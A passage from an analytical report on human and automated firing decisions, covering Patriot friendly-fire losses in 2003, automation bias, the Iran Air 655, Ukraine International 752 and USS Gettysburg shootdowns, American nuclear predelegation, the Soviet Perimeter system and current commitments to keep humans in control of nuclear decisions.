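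Whether the crews' growing confidence was justified depends on whether the batteries' errors were independent. Suppose that each battery wrongly reports a missile once in 100 times. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong together once in 10,000 times, and a second report is strong confirmation. If the same interference misleads both, they may be wrong together almost once in 100 times, and the second report adds hardly anything. The crews treated the reports as independent, but they may not have been, because the radars were near each other.

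The battalion knew about the ghost tracks. In Kuwait before the invasion, Riggs saw an employee of Raytheon, the company that makes Patriot, burst into the operations centre shouting at the soldiers not to shoot. They told him that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. An officer wrote daily reports on the problem, but Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce the tracks for practice. The Army later admitted in an internal report that a battery in Jordan had met the same fault before the war and that units in Kuwait had not heard about it. The crew that shot down White therefore knew that false missiles appeared on their screens, but Riggs's sources said this one looked more credible than any they had seen.

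About 100 miles to the south, another battery's crew saw the symbol for White's companion aircraft change to that of a ballistic missile and received an order to launch. The battery was farther from the apparent danger and had more time, so its officers examined the flight data and held fire. The next day, the screen at the battery that had killed White showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the command post and had authority to fire alone, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did nothing. The tracks were probably friendly aircraft.

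### A system built for a different attack

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Iraq fired nine ballistic missiles at areas Patriot was protecting. Patriot engaged all nine, certainly stopping eight and probably the ninth.

The board found three weaknesses behind the friendly-fire incidents. The encrypted IFF performed very badly, as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air defence units did not share a common picture of the sky, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot also operated largely automatically, with operators who had learned to trust the software, which suited a heavy missile attack but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, more than 4,000 for every Iraqi missile that Patriot engaged.

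A system can be both reliable and dangerous. Patriot shot down a friendly aircraft only about once in every 20,500 sorties, but two of the 11 targets it engaged, or 18 per cent, were friendly aircraft. The other nine were missiles. If Iraq had fired 400 missiles and Patriot had made the same two mistakes, the share would have been about half of one per cent. A commander choosing a mode therefore needs to know how many enemy missiles and friendly aircraft to expect, as well as how often the computer makes mistakes.

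The board wanted safe return corridors for aircraft, a repaired IFF, better links between units, and more operator control over batteries. Hawley's research raises doubts about how much more operator control can achieve.

### Vigilance and automation bias

In 2004 the general in charge of Army air defence training asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The question did not surprise Hawley, who had written a paper in 1992 warning the Army about automatic mode. A member of the team investigating the shootdowns later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

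Two separate problems make supervision hard. The first is loss of vigilance. People who watch a screen on which nothing unusual happens pay less attention as time passes, so they notice a problem late or miss the symbol altogether. The second is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. An operator with this bias sees the symbol but assumes it is correct.

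Automation bias fits the two shootdowns better than a lapse in vigilance, which was the subject of the general's question. Both crews were alert and watching for missiles, but the Army had taught them to believe what the screen showed. Hawley names this over-reliance as a major contributor. *Machine Failing* reports a similar conclusion from the Army's own research, in which a project set up to study the alertness of Patriot operators ended by warning against blaming them too much.

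Reliability makes both problems worse. The longer a system works without error, the less reason an operator sees to check it, and the less practice the operator gets at taking over. When something does go wrong, the operator first has to work out what is happening, which uses up the seconds available for a decision. Hawley therefore rejects the common belief that automation reduces the need for skill. Supervising the system takes more knowledge than pressing buttons, because a supervisor has to understand how the software classifies targets and where it goes wrong. Simulators help, but it is hard to train operators for the extreme situations in which they need to step in.

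*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports an experiment on automation bias in which about 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with advice from either a human or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this effect levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public taking a survey, so the experiment cannot show how often a soldier facing a missile would make the same mistake. But it gives some support to Hawley's worry about short training. A course that teaches crews what a system can do, but not how it fails, could leave them more trusting than complete beginners.

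Hawley would keep automatic modes. In a saturation attack, when there are more simultaneous threats than defenders can handle one by one, operators who check everything could let missiles through. He wants crews who have learned from hard cases when to trust the system and when to look again. Learning this takes more time than the Army has been willing to give them.

### What changed afterwards

The first change came after the loss of the F/A-18, when the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required them to get its specific approval for each engagement. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to get approval, so the rule in effect took Patriot out of the war. Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles, so the delay harmed nobody. Similar restrictions were still in force as of 2017.

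The Army later added oversight to its firing decisions, and trainers began to include incidents like those of 2003 and to teach operators how to question a classification. Hawley thinks the most important change was the acceptance that the system can be wrong. But he also notes that courses were not much longer, soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became expert, and similar incidents still happened in tests of new software when events departed from the script.

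The British commander who reviewed the inquiry asked for an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. These changes don't depend on anyone's judgement during an engagement, and either might have alerted the Tornado's crew to the fault hours before a Patriot shot them down.

Patriot crews now work on a larger scale than in 2003. Aviation Week reports that the Army's air defence command for the Middle East has brought down more than 1,200 missiles and drones in 14 months of the conflict with Iran. That figure covers more than one type of weapon and does not measure mistaken engagements, so it cannot show whether the reforms worked.

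### Bad supervision or bad rules

The Tornado shootdown is weak evidence that humans cannot supervise a fast automatic weapon, though people often cite the 2003 shootdowns as proof of this. The Patriot crew watched the screen, sent the IFF request and applied the rule they had. A more attentive crew with the same rule and information would probably have fired too. *Machine Failing* cites Paul Scharre, an analyst of autonomous weapons, who says that tests before the war had shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the fault or told operators about it in training.

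The shooting down of the F/A-18 does show a failure of supervision. Commanders had the authority to change the rules, and within ten days of the Tornado's loss they used it to put the launchers on standby. But the new arrangement depended on every officer remembering that "ready" now meant "fire". Switching the batteries to semi-automatic as well would have been safer, but it would have slowed the response to real missiles, which might have carried chemical warheads.

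Commanders could not repair the software in ten days. *Machine Failing* blames the way the Army and Raytheon developed it, finishing each stage before starting the next, so that soldiers tried the system only when it was too late to change the basic design. The study also gives an example from 1991, when a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to stop a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers. The computer's timing drifted if it ran for long periods without a restart. Specialists knew about the error and had written a fix, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect anyone to run the computer for that long.

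*Machine Failing* doubts that more experienced operators could have prevented much in 2003, since they had little time and poor IFF information. That is persuasive for the Tornado but less so for the F/A-18, because the battery to the south avoided the same mistake by checking the flight data. Riggs also reports hundreds of false missile tracks during the war. Patriot fired at very few of them, which suggests that crews rejected far more false tracks than they acted on, although some may have required no decision because they disappeared or posed no apparent threat.

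Supervision worked in 2003 when crews had a little more time, data that could contradict the symbol on their screens, and a reason to doubt it. The crew that shot down the Tornado had the time, but the Army had not given them the data or a reason for doubt. A narrower rule would have been their best protection against error, but neither inquiry's public summary names anyone who had the power to narrow it during the war.

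## Aircraft shot down by human decision: Iran Air 655, Ukraine International 752 and USS Gettysburg

The Patriot crews of 2003 acted on labels a computer had given to friendly aircraft, so people who want a human to approve every shot can blame the computer. In three other cases, a person judged a single target, without any automatic firing mode, and shot at an airliner or a friendly jet. All 466 people on the two airliners died. These cases give a rough test of whether a human decision is safer than a rule fixed in advance.

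### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off for Dubai. It left from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with the Iranian air force. Seven minutes later, the cruiser destroyed the airliner with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board. Vincennes had the Aegis combat system, but Captain Will Rogers made the decision to fire.

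The ship's computers recorded the whole engagement. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the recordings with what the crew had reported.

| | Aegis data | Crew's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Height at launch | 12,950 feet and climbing | About 7,800 feet and descending |
| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
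| Transponder | A code that civil aircraft use | Also a military code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Position | Inside its airway, about 3 nautical miles from the centre line | Turning into an attack position |

The radar detected the airliner 47 nautical miles (87 kilometres) away. Rogers learned of a possible threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire, nearly 15 times as long as Prengaman and colleagues allowed for a manual decision. But he was also directing the fight with the gunboats, and US Central Command estimated that he really had less than a minute to decide.

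The inquiry traced the false picture through several steps.

1. A standing order told ships to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy".
2. An operator checked the aircraft's transponder but left his device pointed at Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away from it. A military aircraft on the ground there may have replied, and he announced an F-14.
3. Another sailor put the F-14 label on the large screen in front of the captain.
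4. A petty officer repeatedly called out that the aircraft was descending, although his own console showed it climbing.
5. The officer advising Rogers on air threats passed this on without checking the console in front of him.

Navy medical specialists suggested that the petty officer's error was "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously rejects information that doesn't fit what they expect. The inquiry also considered a simpler explanation, that he had mixed up the numbers for range and altitude. One officer jumped up and said that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him.

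Rogers had planned to fire at 20 nautical miles but waited more than a minute longer. For most of that time he received correct altitude reports. The false reports of a descent began only 20 to 30 seconds before he decided to fire. His superior had also agreed to the firing, but had no usable live data on the aircraft and relied on what Vincennes told him. The frigate USS Sides, about 18 nautical miles away, had its own radar, and its captain judged the aircraft harmless. Calling Sides would have been a better second check than calling headquarters.

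The inquiry concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the altitude error was decisive. He argued that an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still attack, and that it would still have been an assumed enemy without the F-14 label. If he was right, the standing order contributed more to the shootdown than the petty officer did. Central Command later had the order corrected.

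The large screen could not show altitude in real time, so officers had to look for it on a smaller display. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the Navy would change the displays and give operators psychological tests, but would not discipline anyone.

### Ukraine International 752

On 8 January 2020, a missile unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down a Ukrainian Boeing 737 minutes after it left Tehran for Kyiv, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired missiles at American troops in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected retaliation. According to Janes, the weapon was a Tor-M1, a tracked vehicle that carries short-range missiles.

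WGBH's *Iranian report details chain of mistakes in shooting down Ukrainian passenger plane* (2020) gives Iran's account that the unit had moved that night and its crew had not realigned the radar with north. Iran's first report put the error at 107 degrees, and its final report, in March 2021, at 105. An airliner climbing from the airport, south-east of the unit, therefore seemed to be approaching from the south-west, roughly the direction of Iraq.

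*Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752*, part of a Canadian government investigation, notes that the operator had to contact a coordination centre to verify a target and get approval to fire. According to Janes, he tried within 30 seconds of detecting the aircraft, but the centre never received his message. The centre had cleared the flight for take-off minutes earlier, so it might have recognised the mistake. He fired without a reply, and DW reports that he launched a second missile 30 seconds later because the target was still on the same course.

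General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, head of the Guards' aerospace force, said three days after the shootdown that the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide. If so, the misidentification created the time limit. A cruise missile flying at 250 metres per second covers 2.5 kilometres in ten seconds and may be about to hit something, whereas the airliner was slower and threatened nothing. The operator had at least 30 more seconds of radar data before the second launch, but by then it may have been too late, since Iran's final report attributes the crash to the first missile.

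A misaligned radar gives the wrong bearing, but it still measures distance, speed and height correctly. The operator could therefore have seen a large aircraft climbing normally. Some versions of the Tor can also query transponders, and the airliner's transponder was working.

In *Command and Control Failures*, Canada's forensic team called the misalignment claim unsubstantiated and said Iran never explained why commanders failed to notice the problem and order the operator to stand down. The team also doubted that, on a night of such high alert, the unit had been on standby until five minutes before the flight took off. Iran left questions about the operator's training and supervision unanswered. Agnès Callamard, then a United Nations special rapporteur, also found contradictions in Iran's explanations. The ten seconds and the failed message are therefore weak evidence of how fast anyone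 had to decide, because they come from a government with an interest in blaming one man.

### USS Gettysburg

By December 2024, Houthi forces in Yemen had tried to attack US Navy forces more than 200 times in just over a year. Early on 22 December, local time, two F/A-18 fighters were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The cruiser USS Gettysburg, which was in charge of air defence for the carrier's group, mistook them for Houthi cruise missiles and fired one missile at each. The first crew ejected just before the missile hit their aircraft, and rescuers picked them up. The second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other fighter.

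Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes the Navy's investigation, which found that Gettysburg's IFF equipment had been failing for weeks. Link 16, the network ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. The crew believed that both were working and that all friendly aircraft had landed, so they labelled the returning jets "unknown".

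TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the cruiser had reduced its radar coverage to let a helicopter land, and restored it only shortly before firing. The radar aircraft overhead was also having problems. The captain therefore had much worse information than Rogers had in 1988.

Other people saw the mistake quickly. The carrier group's lawyer noticed friendly tracks where there was supposed to be a missile, and someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." But the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. TWZ reports that Gettysburg's crew ignored or did not hear calls to stop.

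The investigators judged the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" (quoted in Task & Purpose) and said that people at several levels could have prevented it. The Navy removed him the following month. The 1988 inquiry found that Rogers acted prudently on the information he was given, while the 2024 investigators judged Gettysburg's captain on all the information available to him. Rogers might have failed the later test, since his own crew's consoles showed the correct altitude.

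The investigators also blamed poor preparation. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group and took no part in planning that day's strikes. The Navy then found the same IFF fault on other ships and has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis problems since the shootdown.

### Would a fixed rule have held fire?

The answer depends on the rule. The rules below are examples, and none of these ships or units is known to have used them for automatic firing.

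| Aircraft | Conditions that would probably have led to a shot | Conditions that would probably have prevented one | A useful second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | From Iran, approaching, no answer to warnings | Fire only at 500 knots or more | Read the altitude on a console, or ask USS Sides |
| Flight 752 | Approaching from the direction of Iraq, no reply from command | Fire only if the target is too fast for a climbing airliner | Reach the coordination centre, and hold fire until it answers |
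| The F/A-18s | Approaching, "unknown", no IFF reply | Fire only if the target is too fast for a jet preparing to land | Ask the carrier which aircraft are still in the air |

The 500-knot figure comes from the sample firing order that Prengaman and colleagues printed. A machine applying that order would not have fired on Iran Air 655, and probably not on the other aircraft either, because a climbing airliner and a jet coming in to land normally fly well below that speed.

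But such an order is safe mainly because it leaves the harder targets to people. According to the 1988 inquiry, Iranian F-14s patrolled at 350 to 400 knots, and an Airbus normally climbed at 350 to 370. A minimum speed low enough to include a patrolling F-14 would also have included the airliner. An officer worried about fighters or drones would have been tempted to lower the minimum, as a Phalanx crew might to catch a slow drone.

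A rule against firing on civil aircraft would have helped in some cases, depending on how the machine recognised an airliner. Iran Air 655 was in its airway and transmitting a civil code, so a rule protecting aircraft that met either condition would have spared it. For flight 752, a rule based on position would have failed because the misaligned radar showed the airliner in the wrong place. A rule based on transponder signals could have worked if the unit had the equipment to read them. Neither rule would have protected the F/A-18s, which needed a safe return corridor like the one the Defense Science Board wanted after the Patriot losses.

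These exclusions also create gaps that an attacker can use. Airways covered more than half of the Persian Gulf in 1988, and Iranian military aircraft sometimes followed them and used civil codes. American orders warned that a suicide attack would most likely come from an aircraft behaving normally. A navy that adopted a firm exclusion would accept some risk to its ships to protect the passengers on more than a thousand flights a week. A captain would find it hard to weigh that risk for the first time while under attack.

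A second check works only if the person making it has separate information and the crew knows what to do without an answer. Rogers's superior had no separate information when he approved the shot. The Iranian operator fired when he got no answer, even though his orders required approval. A rule to hold fire without an answer would have been safer, but an enemy could then have stopped the whole unit from firing by jamming the link.

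### Poor judgement or poor information

Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* captured the first reaction to the Vincennes inquiry, that Aegis had worked and the sailors had failed. The case supports a strong argument for more automation, because the computer tracked a climbing aircraft throughout and its measurements could not be distorted by fear or expectation. A rule allowing fire only at descending targets would have prevented the shot.

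The opposite reading is that the crews were already depending on machines that gave them poor or badly presented information. Vincennes's screen did not show the altitude, the Iranian radar pointed the wrong way, and Gettysburg's IFF failed without the crew's knowledge. Bode and Watts say that operators of air defence systems are "unintentionally, set up to fail", because they have very little time to question a complex system. On this view, removing the operator would remove the only person who might notice the fault.

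Automation would have helped most on Vincennes, where correct data reached the consoles but the crew misreported it. It would have helped least on Gettysburg, where a machine using the same faulty IFF would have detected two unknown aircraft approaching. Ukraine International 752 falls in between, because the bearing was wrong but the speed and height were probably right.

Three disasters cannot show whether people or automatic rules make fewer mistakes, because they leave out the occasions when people held fire. In the month before the Vincennes shootdown, American ships in the Gulf issued 150 challenges to aircraft, two of them to airliners, and shot none down. Some of the aircraft presumably answered or turned away, but an automatic rule loose enough to shoot down Iran Air 655 would have had many earlier chances to fire.

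The Gettysburg's crew fired at a second friendly jet within about a minute of the first and targeted a third, although they did not fire at it. This gives little support to the idea that human mistakes are easier to stop than a faulty rule, under which a weapon fires at every aircraft that meets the conditions until somebody changes the rule.

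## Nuclear weapons: authority delegated before an attack

From 1956, American presidents gave some military officers advance permission to use nuclear weapons in an emergency, under stated conditions, without asking first. This is called predelegation. The presidents feared that a surprise attack would leave no time to consult them, or would kill them. Most of the evidence comes from documents that the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, obtained through declassification appeals. Like the firing conditions on an Aegis ship, these rules were authorised in advance, but they relied on a general or an admiral rather than a machine to carry them out.

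### Nuclear weapons for air defence

Advance authority to use nuclear weapons began with air defence. In 1955 a panel under James Killian, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recommended nuclear warheads as the main armament against Soviet bombers. Anti-aircraft weapons of the time often missed, but a nuclear blast could destroy a bomber and its bombs without a direct hit. The panel also wanted the military to have "advance authority for the instant use of atomic warheads", according to the National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010), which presents research by the historian Christopher Bright.

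The panel reasoned that defenders should attack bombers as far from their targets as possible, and would have little chance of getting permission in the hectic period after detection. A bomber flying at 500 knots takes about 13 minutes to cover 200 kilometres. That is a very long time for a Phalanx operator, but it may be too short to find the President, explain the situation and get an answer. An officer on the spot could still decide on each target.

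President Dwight Eisenhower signed the authorisation in April 1956, before the weapons were ready. Genie, a nuclear rocket for fighter aircraft, entered service in January 1957, and the Army's ground-launched Nike-Hercules missile followed. By 1961 air-defence weapons made up as much as a fifth of the American nuclear arsenal.

The Pentagon publicised the weapons but wanted to keep the authority to use them secret. General Earle Partridge, who ran continental air defence, revealed it in a magazine interview in 1957. He said his forces could use any weapon they had, without asking anyone, if there was a hostile aircraft in the system. He added that they would probably be on the phone to people "when the thing went off".

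That rule depends on correctly identifying aircraft as hostile. The Killian panel argued that the warheads would do little harm to people on the ground, but they could still destroy a misidentified airliner. Bright suggests that these may have been among the most dangerous nuclear weapons, because they were numerous and widely dispersed, and officers could use them on their own authority.

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, restricted that authority by allowing only conventional explosives in the Florida area. General John Gerhart, the air-defence commander, asked whether this restriction overrode his standing permission and warned that most Nike-Hercules sites had no conventional warheads. The Joint Chiefs confirmed the restriction, but would allow nuclear weapons if a "pattern of actions elsewhere" indicated an attack.

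The unit on its way to Florida had conventional warheads on all 72 of its missiles, so it could obey. Elsewhere, a check found only two conventional warheads at each of 34 sites. A commander at one of those sites who wanted to avoid using nuclear weapons would have had only nuclear warheads left after firing two missiles.

### Instructions for senior commanders

In May 1957 Eisenhower approved guidelines for a wider range of attacks, and officials spent more than two years turning them into instructions. Burr (2001) shows that Eisenhower kept tightening the wording because he feared a vague phrase could lead to reckless or accidental use. He told officials in 1958 that giving authority to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out". He also opposed letting senior commanders delegate their authority without his approval.

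The instructions went to a few named posts, including the commanders of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic and the head of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and long-range missiles. The instructions covered nuclear attacks on the United States, submarine missile launches against it, and major attacks on large American forces abroad. Eisenhower wanted to rule out a nuclear response to a minor clash.

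The Joint Chiefs of Staff's heavily redacted *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* gives some of the conditions on the authority delegated to Strategic Air Command.

- The urgency of the situation must clearly rule out a decision by the President or a successor.
- The commander must make sure that he is not assuming the authority "through accident or misinformation".
- Before retaliating for a nuclear attack on the United States, he must confirm through procedures approved by the President that the attack has happened.
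- The authority lasts only until he can reach the President or a successor.

An earlier draft, *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* (1957), also limited the size and number of weapons to what was necessary and required an immediate report to the President.

President Lyndon Johnson approved updated instructions in March 1964. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, summarised them in the White House's *Summary of the existing plans for emergency use of nuclear weapons* (1964).

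| Situation | Duty to contact the President | Permitted targets |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the US from air or space | None, if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack | Military targets in the air |
| Imminent missile attack on the US from the sea | None, if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack | Military targets at sea |
| Nuclear attack on the US that has already happened | Every effort | The Soviet Union |
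| Major assault on major US forces at sea or abroad | Every effort consistent with preserving the command | The attacking forces, but not the Soviet Union itself |

Bundy attributed the difference between the first two cases and the others to Eisenhower's belief that using nuclear weapons was a much less serious decision if they would hit only military forces. ARI makes a similar distinction by exempting weapons that shoot down projectiles, and supporters of orbital interceptors could cite Eisenhower as a precedent. But unlike projectiles, bombers have crews, and a submarine that seems about to launch may only be on patrol.

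In the last case, a commander could use nuclear weapons first, in response to a conventional attack. Eisenhower had doubts about this, but it fitted NATO's plans at the time, which assumed early nuclear use in a major European war. The ban on striking the Soviet Union itself was meant to stop a battle over Berlin from turning into a world war, but it could only have worked if Soviet leaders had also held back.

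### An error in the rule

Bundy's summary named the Soviet Union as the only target of retaliation for an attack on the United States. But General Andrew Goodpaster explained in a March 1964 note that the instructions covered every "Sino-Soviet" country except Yugoslavia (National Security Archive, 2018). If a Soviet attack had killed the President, commanders could have destroyed China as well, even if China had done nothing. A living president could have chosen to spare China under the main war plan.

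The Eisenhower-era memorandum to Strategic Air Command directs retaliation against "the enemy identified as responsible for the attack". Either the rule became broader later, or the censored paragraphs treated the two countries as one enemy.

The conditions for retaliation were also too weak given its consequences. Commanders could retaliate if they confirmed a nuclear explosion on American soil and could not reach the President or a successor. Confirming an explosion did not establish who had caused it or whether it was deliberate. An accidental explosion near a command centre could have met both conditions by also cutting communications. Patriot crews had a similar problem in 2003, when they treated reports as independent confirmation although the reports may have had a common cause.

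Johnson's advisers recommended changing the instructions in October 1968. The White House's *Notes of the Meeting* (1968) list three changes. Commanders would respond against the Soviet Union or China, not both, and could limit the response if the attack was small or accidental. They would answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. The instructions would also come in two documents instead of one. Walt Rostow, who had succeeded Bundy, called the old arrangement "dangerous." Johnson approved the changes the next day.

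By then the 1964 instructions had been in force for four and a half years. Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, could not establish why the correction took so long. Robert McNamara, defence secretary until early 1968, had argued for more flexible nuclear plans, but the instructions he recommended to Johnson in 1964 were less flexible than the main war plan. The officials who drafted the rule got it wrong even though they had months to think about it, far longer than anyone would have had during an attack.

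### Secrecy and civilian control

Eisenhower wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions, and each had to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, worried that the instructions would leak to allied governments, which might then restrict the use of nuclear weapons on their territory or expel American forces. The allies had the most reason to want to know about them, because commanders could have started a nuclear war in their countries.

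American voters did not know either. In 1964 the Republican presidential candidate, Barry Goldwater, raised the subject of predelegation, and Johnson denied that any such authority existed. Bundy urged him to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson did not correct the record. In 1975 a study for Congress, *Authority to order the use of nuclear weapons*, concluded that the President could delegate his authority almost without limit, but could not establish whether any president had done so.

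Secrecy also made it harder to find errors. According to Burr, even people writing top-secret studies on the weaknesses of military communications could not freely discuss predelegation, although those weaknesses were the reason for it. Tom Johnson's *Notes of Meeting* (1968), the version of the October 1968 record in the government's official history series, leaves out all three changes.

Some secrecy was reasonable, because an enemy who knew the exact conditions could try to imitate or avoid them. This justifies hiding the technical details, but not hiding from the public that generals could start a nuclear war.

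Predelegation also shifts power from elected leaders to the military, and the documents show some confusion about who would take over the President's authority. According to notes from a March 1964 briefing, it would pass to the Vice President, then the defence secretary. There was no Vice President at the time, and by law the Speaker of the House came next, so a commander trying to reach the lawful successor might have called the wrong person.

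How far down the authority went is less certain. Daniel Ellsberg, a former Pentagon analyst, claimed in 1977 that some officers as junior as major had presidential authority to order a nuclear attack, as NZPA's *Minor officers 'had N-attack authority'* reported. His claim remains unproven. The declassified papers name only very senior commanders, although by 1968 they included arrangements for passing a commander's authority to someone else if he was unavailable.

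It is also unclear whether predelegation still exists. Unnamed sources told the Los Angeles Times in 1998 that parts of it still existed (*Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*). Burr wrote in 2012 that it might have survived or been replaced by plans to protect the President's successors.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union dealt with the same fear by building Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand by Western writers, a system for ordering retaliation after an attack had destroyed the leadership. Moscow has published nothing comparable to the American instructions, so most descriptions rely on former Soviet officers and officials who spoke after the Cold War. One of them was Valery Yarynich, a missile officer who had worked on the system.

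In the usual account, Perimeter works in five steps.

1. During a crisis, Soviet leaders switch the system on.
2. Sensors look for the light, ground shocks and radiation of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. If they detect explosions, the system checks whether it can still communicate with the General Staff, the military high command.
4. If it cannot, launch authority passes to a small crew in a deep bunker.
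5. The crew fires command rockets, which fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles.

The command rockets are the best-documented part of Perimeter. The Soviet Union tested them and put the system into service in the mid-1980s, and the head of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it still existed. Some former officials described a version that could launch without a crew, while others said the leadership had considered one and rejected it. Nobody outside Russia can check whether today's crew could refuse to fire, or what changes Russia has made since the Cold War.

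ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a podcast episode with two former American officials, includes an argument that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command but the United States does not. Yarynich saw a benefit for both sides. Leaders who trusted Perimeter to retaliate after their deaths could wait when a warning was doubtful, while leaders without it might feel they had to launch at once. The benefit depends on the system working properly and on leaders believing that it will.

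The two countries gave people different parts of the decision.

| | American commanders under the 1964 instructions | Perimeter in the usual account |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides that an attack has happened | The commander, through approved procedures | Sensors and a computer |
| Who can order retaliation | Named commanders | The duty crew in the bunker |
| Activation | No separate step is known | Leaders switch it on in a crisis |
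| What ends the authority | Contact with the President or a successor | Leaders switch it off, or the link to the General Staff still works |

Requiring leaders to switch Perimeter on limits the time in which a false alarm can do harm. In peacetime, a failed sensor and a broken cable would not give its crew authority to launch. But the system would be on during a crisis, when a crew would be most ready to believe an attack had happened. It would also be useless if a first strike killed the leaders before they switched it on. The American instructions were always in force, so they covered a surprise attack better but also left a risk of a mistaken response every day.

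Locks can enforce rules like these physically. In 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, so that nobody could arm them without the right code. A lock protects civilian control only if someone outside the unit holds the code, but under predelegation a commander who cannot reach the President must still be able to get it. The published parts of the instructions don't cover how he would do so, so it is impossible to tell how well the locks protected against a commander who misjudged the situation.

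Withdrawing the authority took time. Johnson could change the instructions with a signature, but the new ones took effect only after the commanders had been briefed, about three weeks later at the earliest. The instructions passed from Eisenhower to Kennedy to Johnson, and the published text contains no expiry date. An expiry date would have forced each president to reread them or let them lapse.

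### Present commitments on human control

The current commitments mainly address the prospect of artificial intelligence in nuclear command. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. In December 2024 Congress added a related statement of policy to the annual defence law, that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action. The provision sets no technical test and no penalty.

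In November 2024 President Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is a political commitment, with no inspections or agreed definition of control. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, call it a valuable first step. They say nuclear operations are a low priority for now in the Pentagon's adoption of AI, although work continues in areas such as cybersecurity.

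The Biden administration also issued National Security Memorandum 25 on AI in October 2024. An accompanying framework barred agencies from using AI to remove the human from the nuclear decisions that the 2022 review covered. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance". It also ordered an update of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, but it does not mention nuclear weapons.

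Commentators disagree about the new memorandum's general direction. EPIC, an American privacy organisation, says it gives agencies little guidance on protecting rights. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) interprets it and an executive order issued days earlier as signs of greater caution. For nuclear weapons, the most likely effect is that the framework's explicit ban no longer applies, since the framework was guidance associated with Memorandum 25. A presidential memorandum cannot repeal the 2024 law, and this one did not withdraw from the statement with China. It also ordered a classified annex, which may contain a new nuclear rule.

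None of these commitments clearly rules out predelegation. The statement with China requires a human to decide but does not specify which human, so a general acting on advance authority would satisfy it. Perimeter's crew would also satisfy it, if they really can refuse to launch. Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that states need to turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. Eisenhower's instructions already had several safeguards, including named commanders, a procedure for confirming an attack and an end to the authority once contact returned. They still allowed commanders to start a nuclear war in response to a conventional attack.

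## Golden Dome and interceptors in orbit

Golden Dome, which President Donald Trump ordered in January 2025, is a planned American defence against every kind of missile attack. Its most ambitious part would be a network of interceptors in orbit, able to hit a nuclear missile within about three minutes of its launch. Eisenhower gave generals authority in advance because they might not reach him in time. An interceptor in orbit might have to fire before anyone could reach even a general. The authority to fire would then lie in a rule that a computer carries out, and the target might be a nuclear power's rocket.

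### Plans for 2028 and 2035

General Michael Guetlein of the US Space Force, who runs Golden Dome, described its two stages in September 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), the first stage, due by 2028, will connect weapons that the United States already has. It is meant to stop either an attack by a small hostile state or a "decapitation" strike, a surprise attack on US leaders. The second stage, due by 2035, would add lasers and other technology that isn't ready yet.

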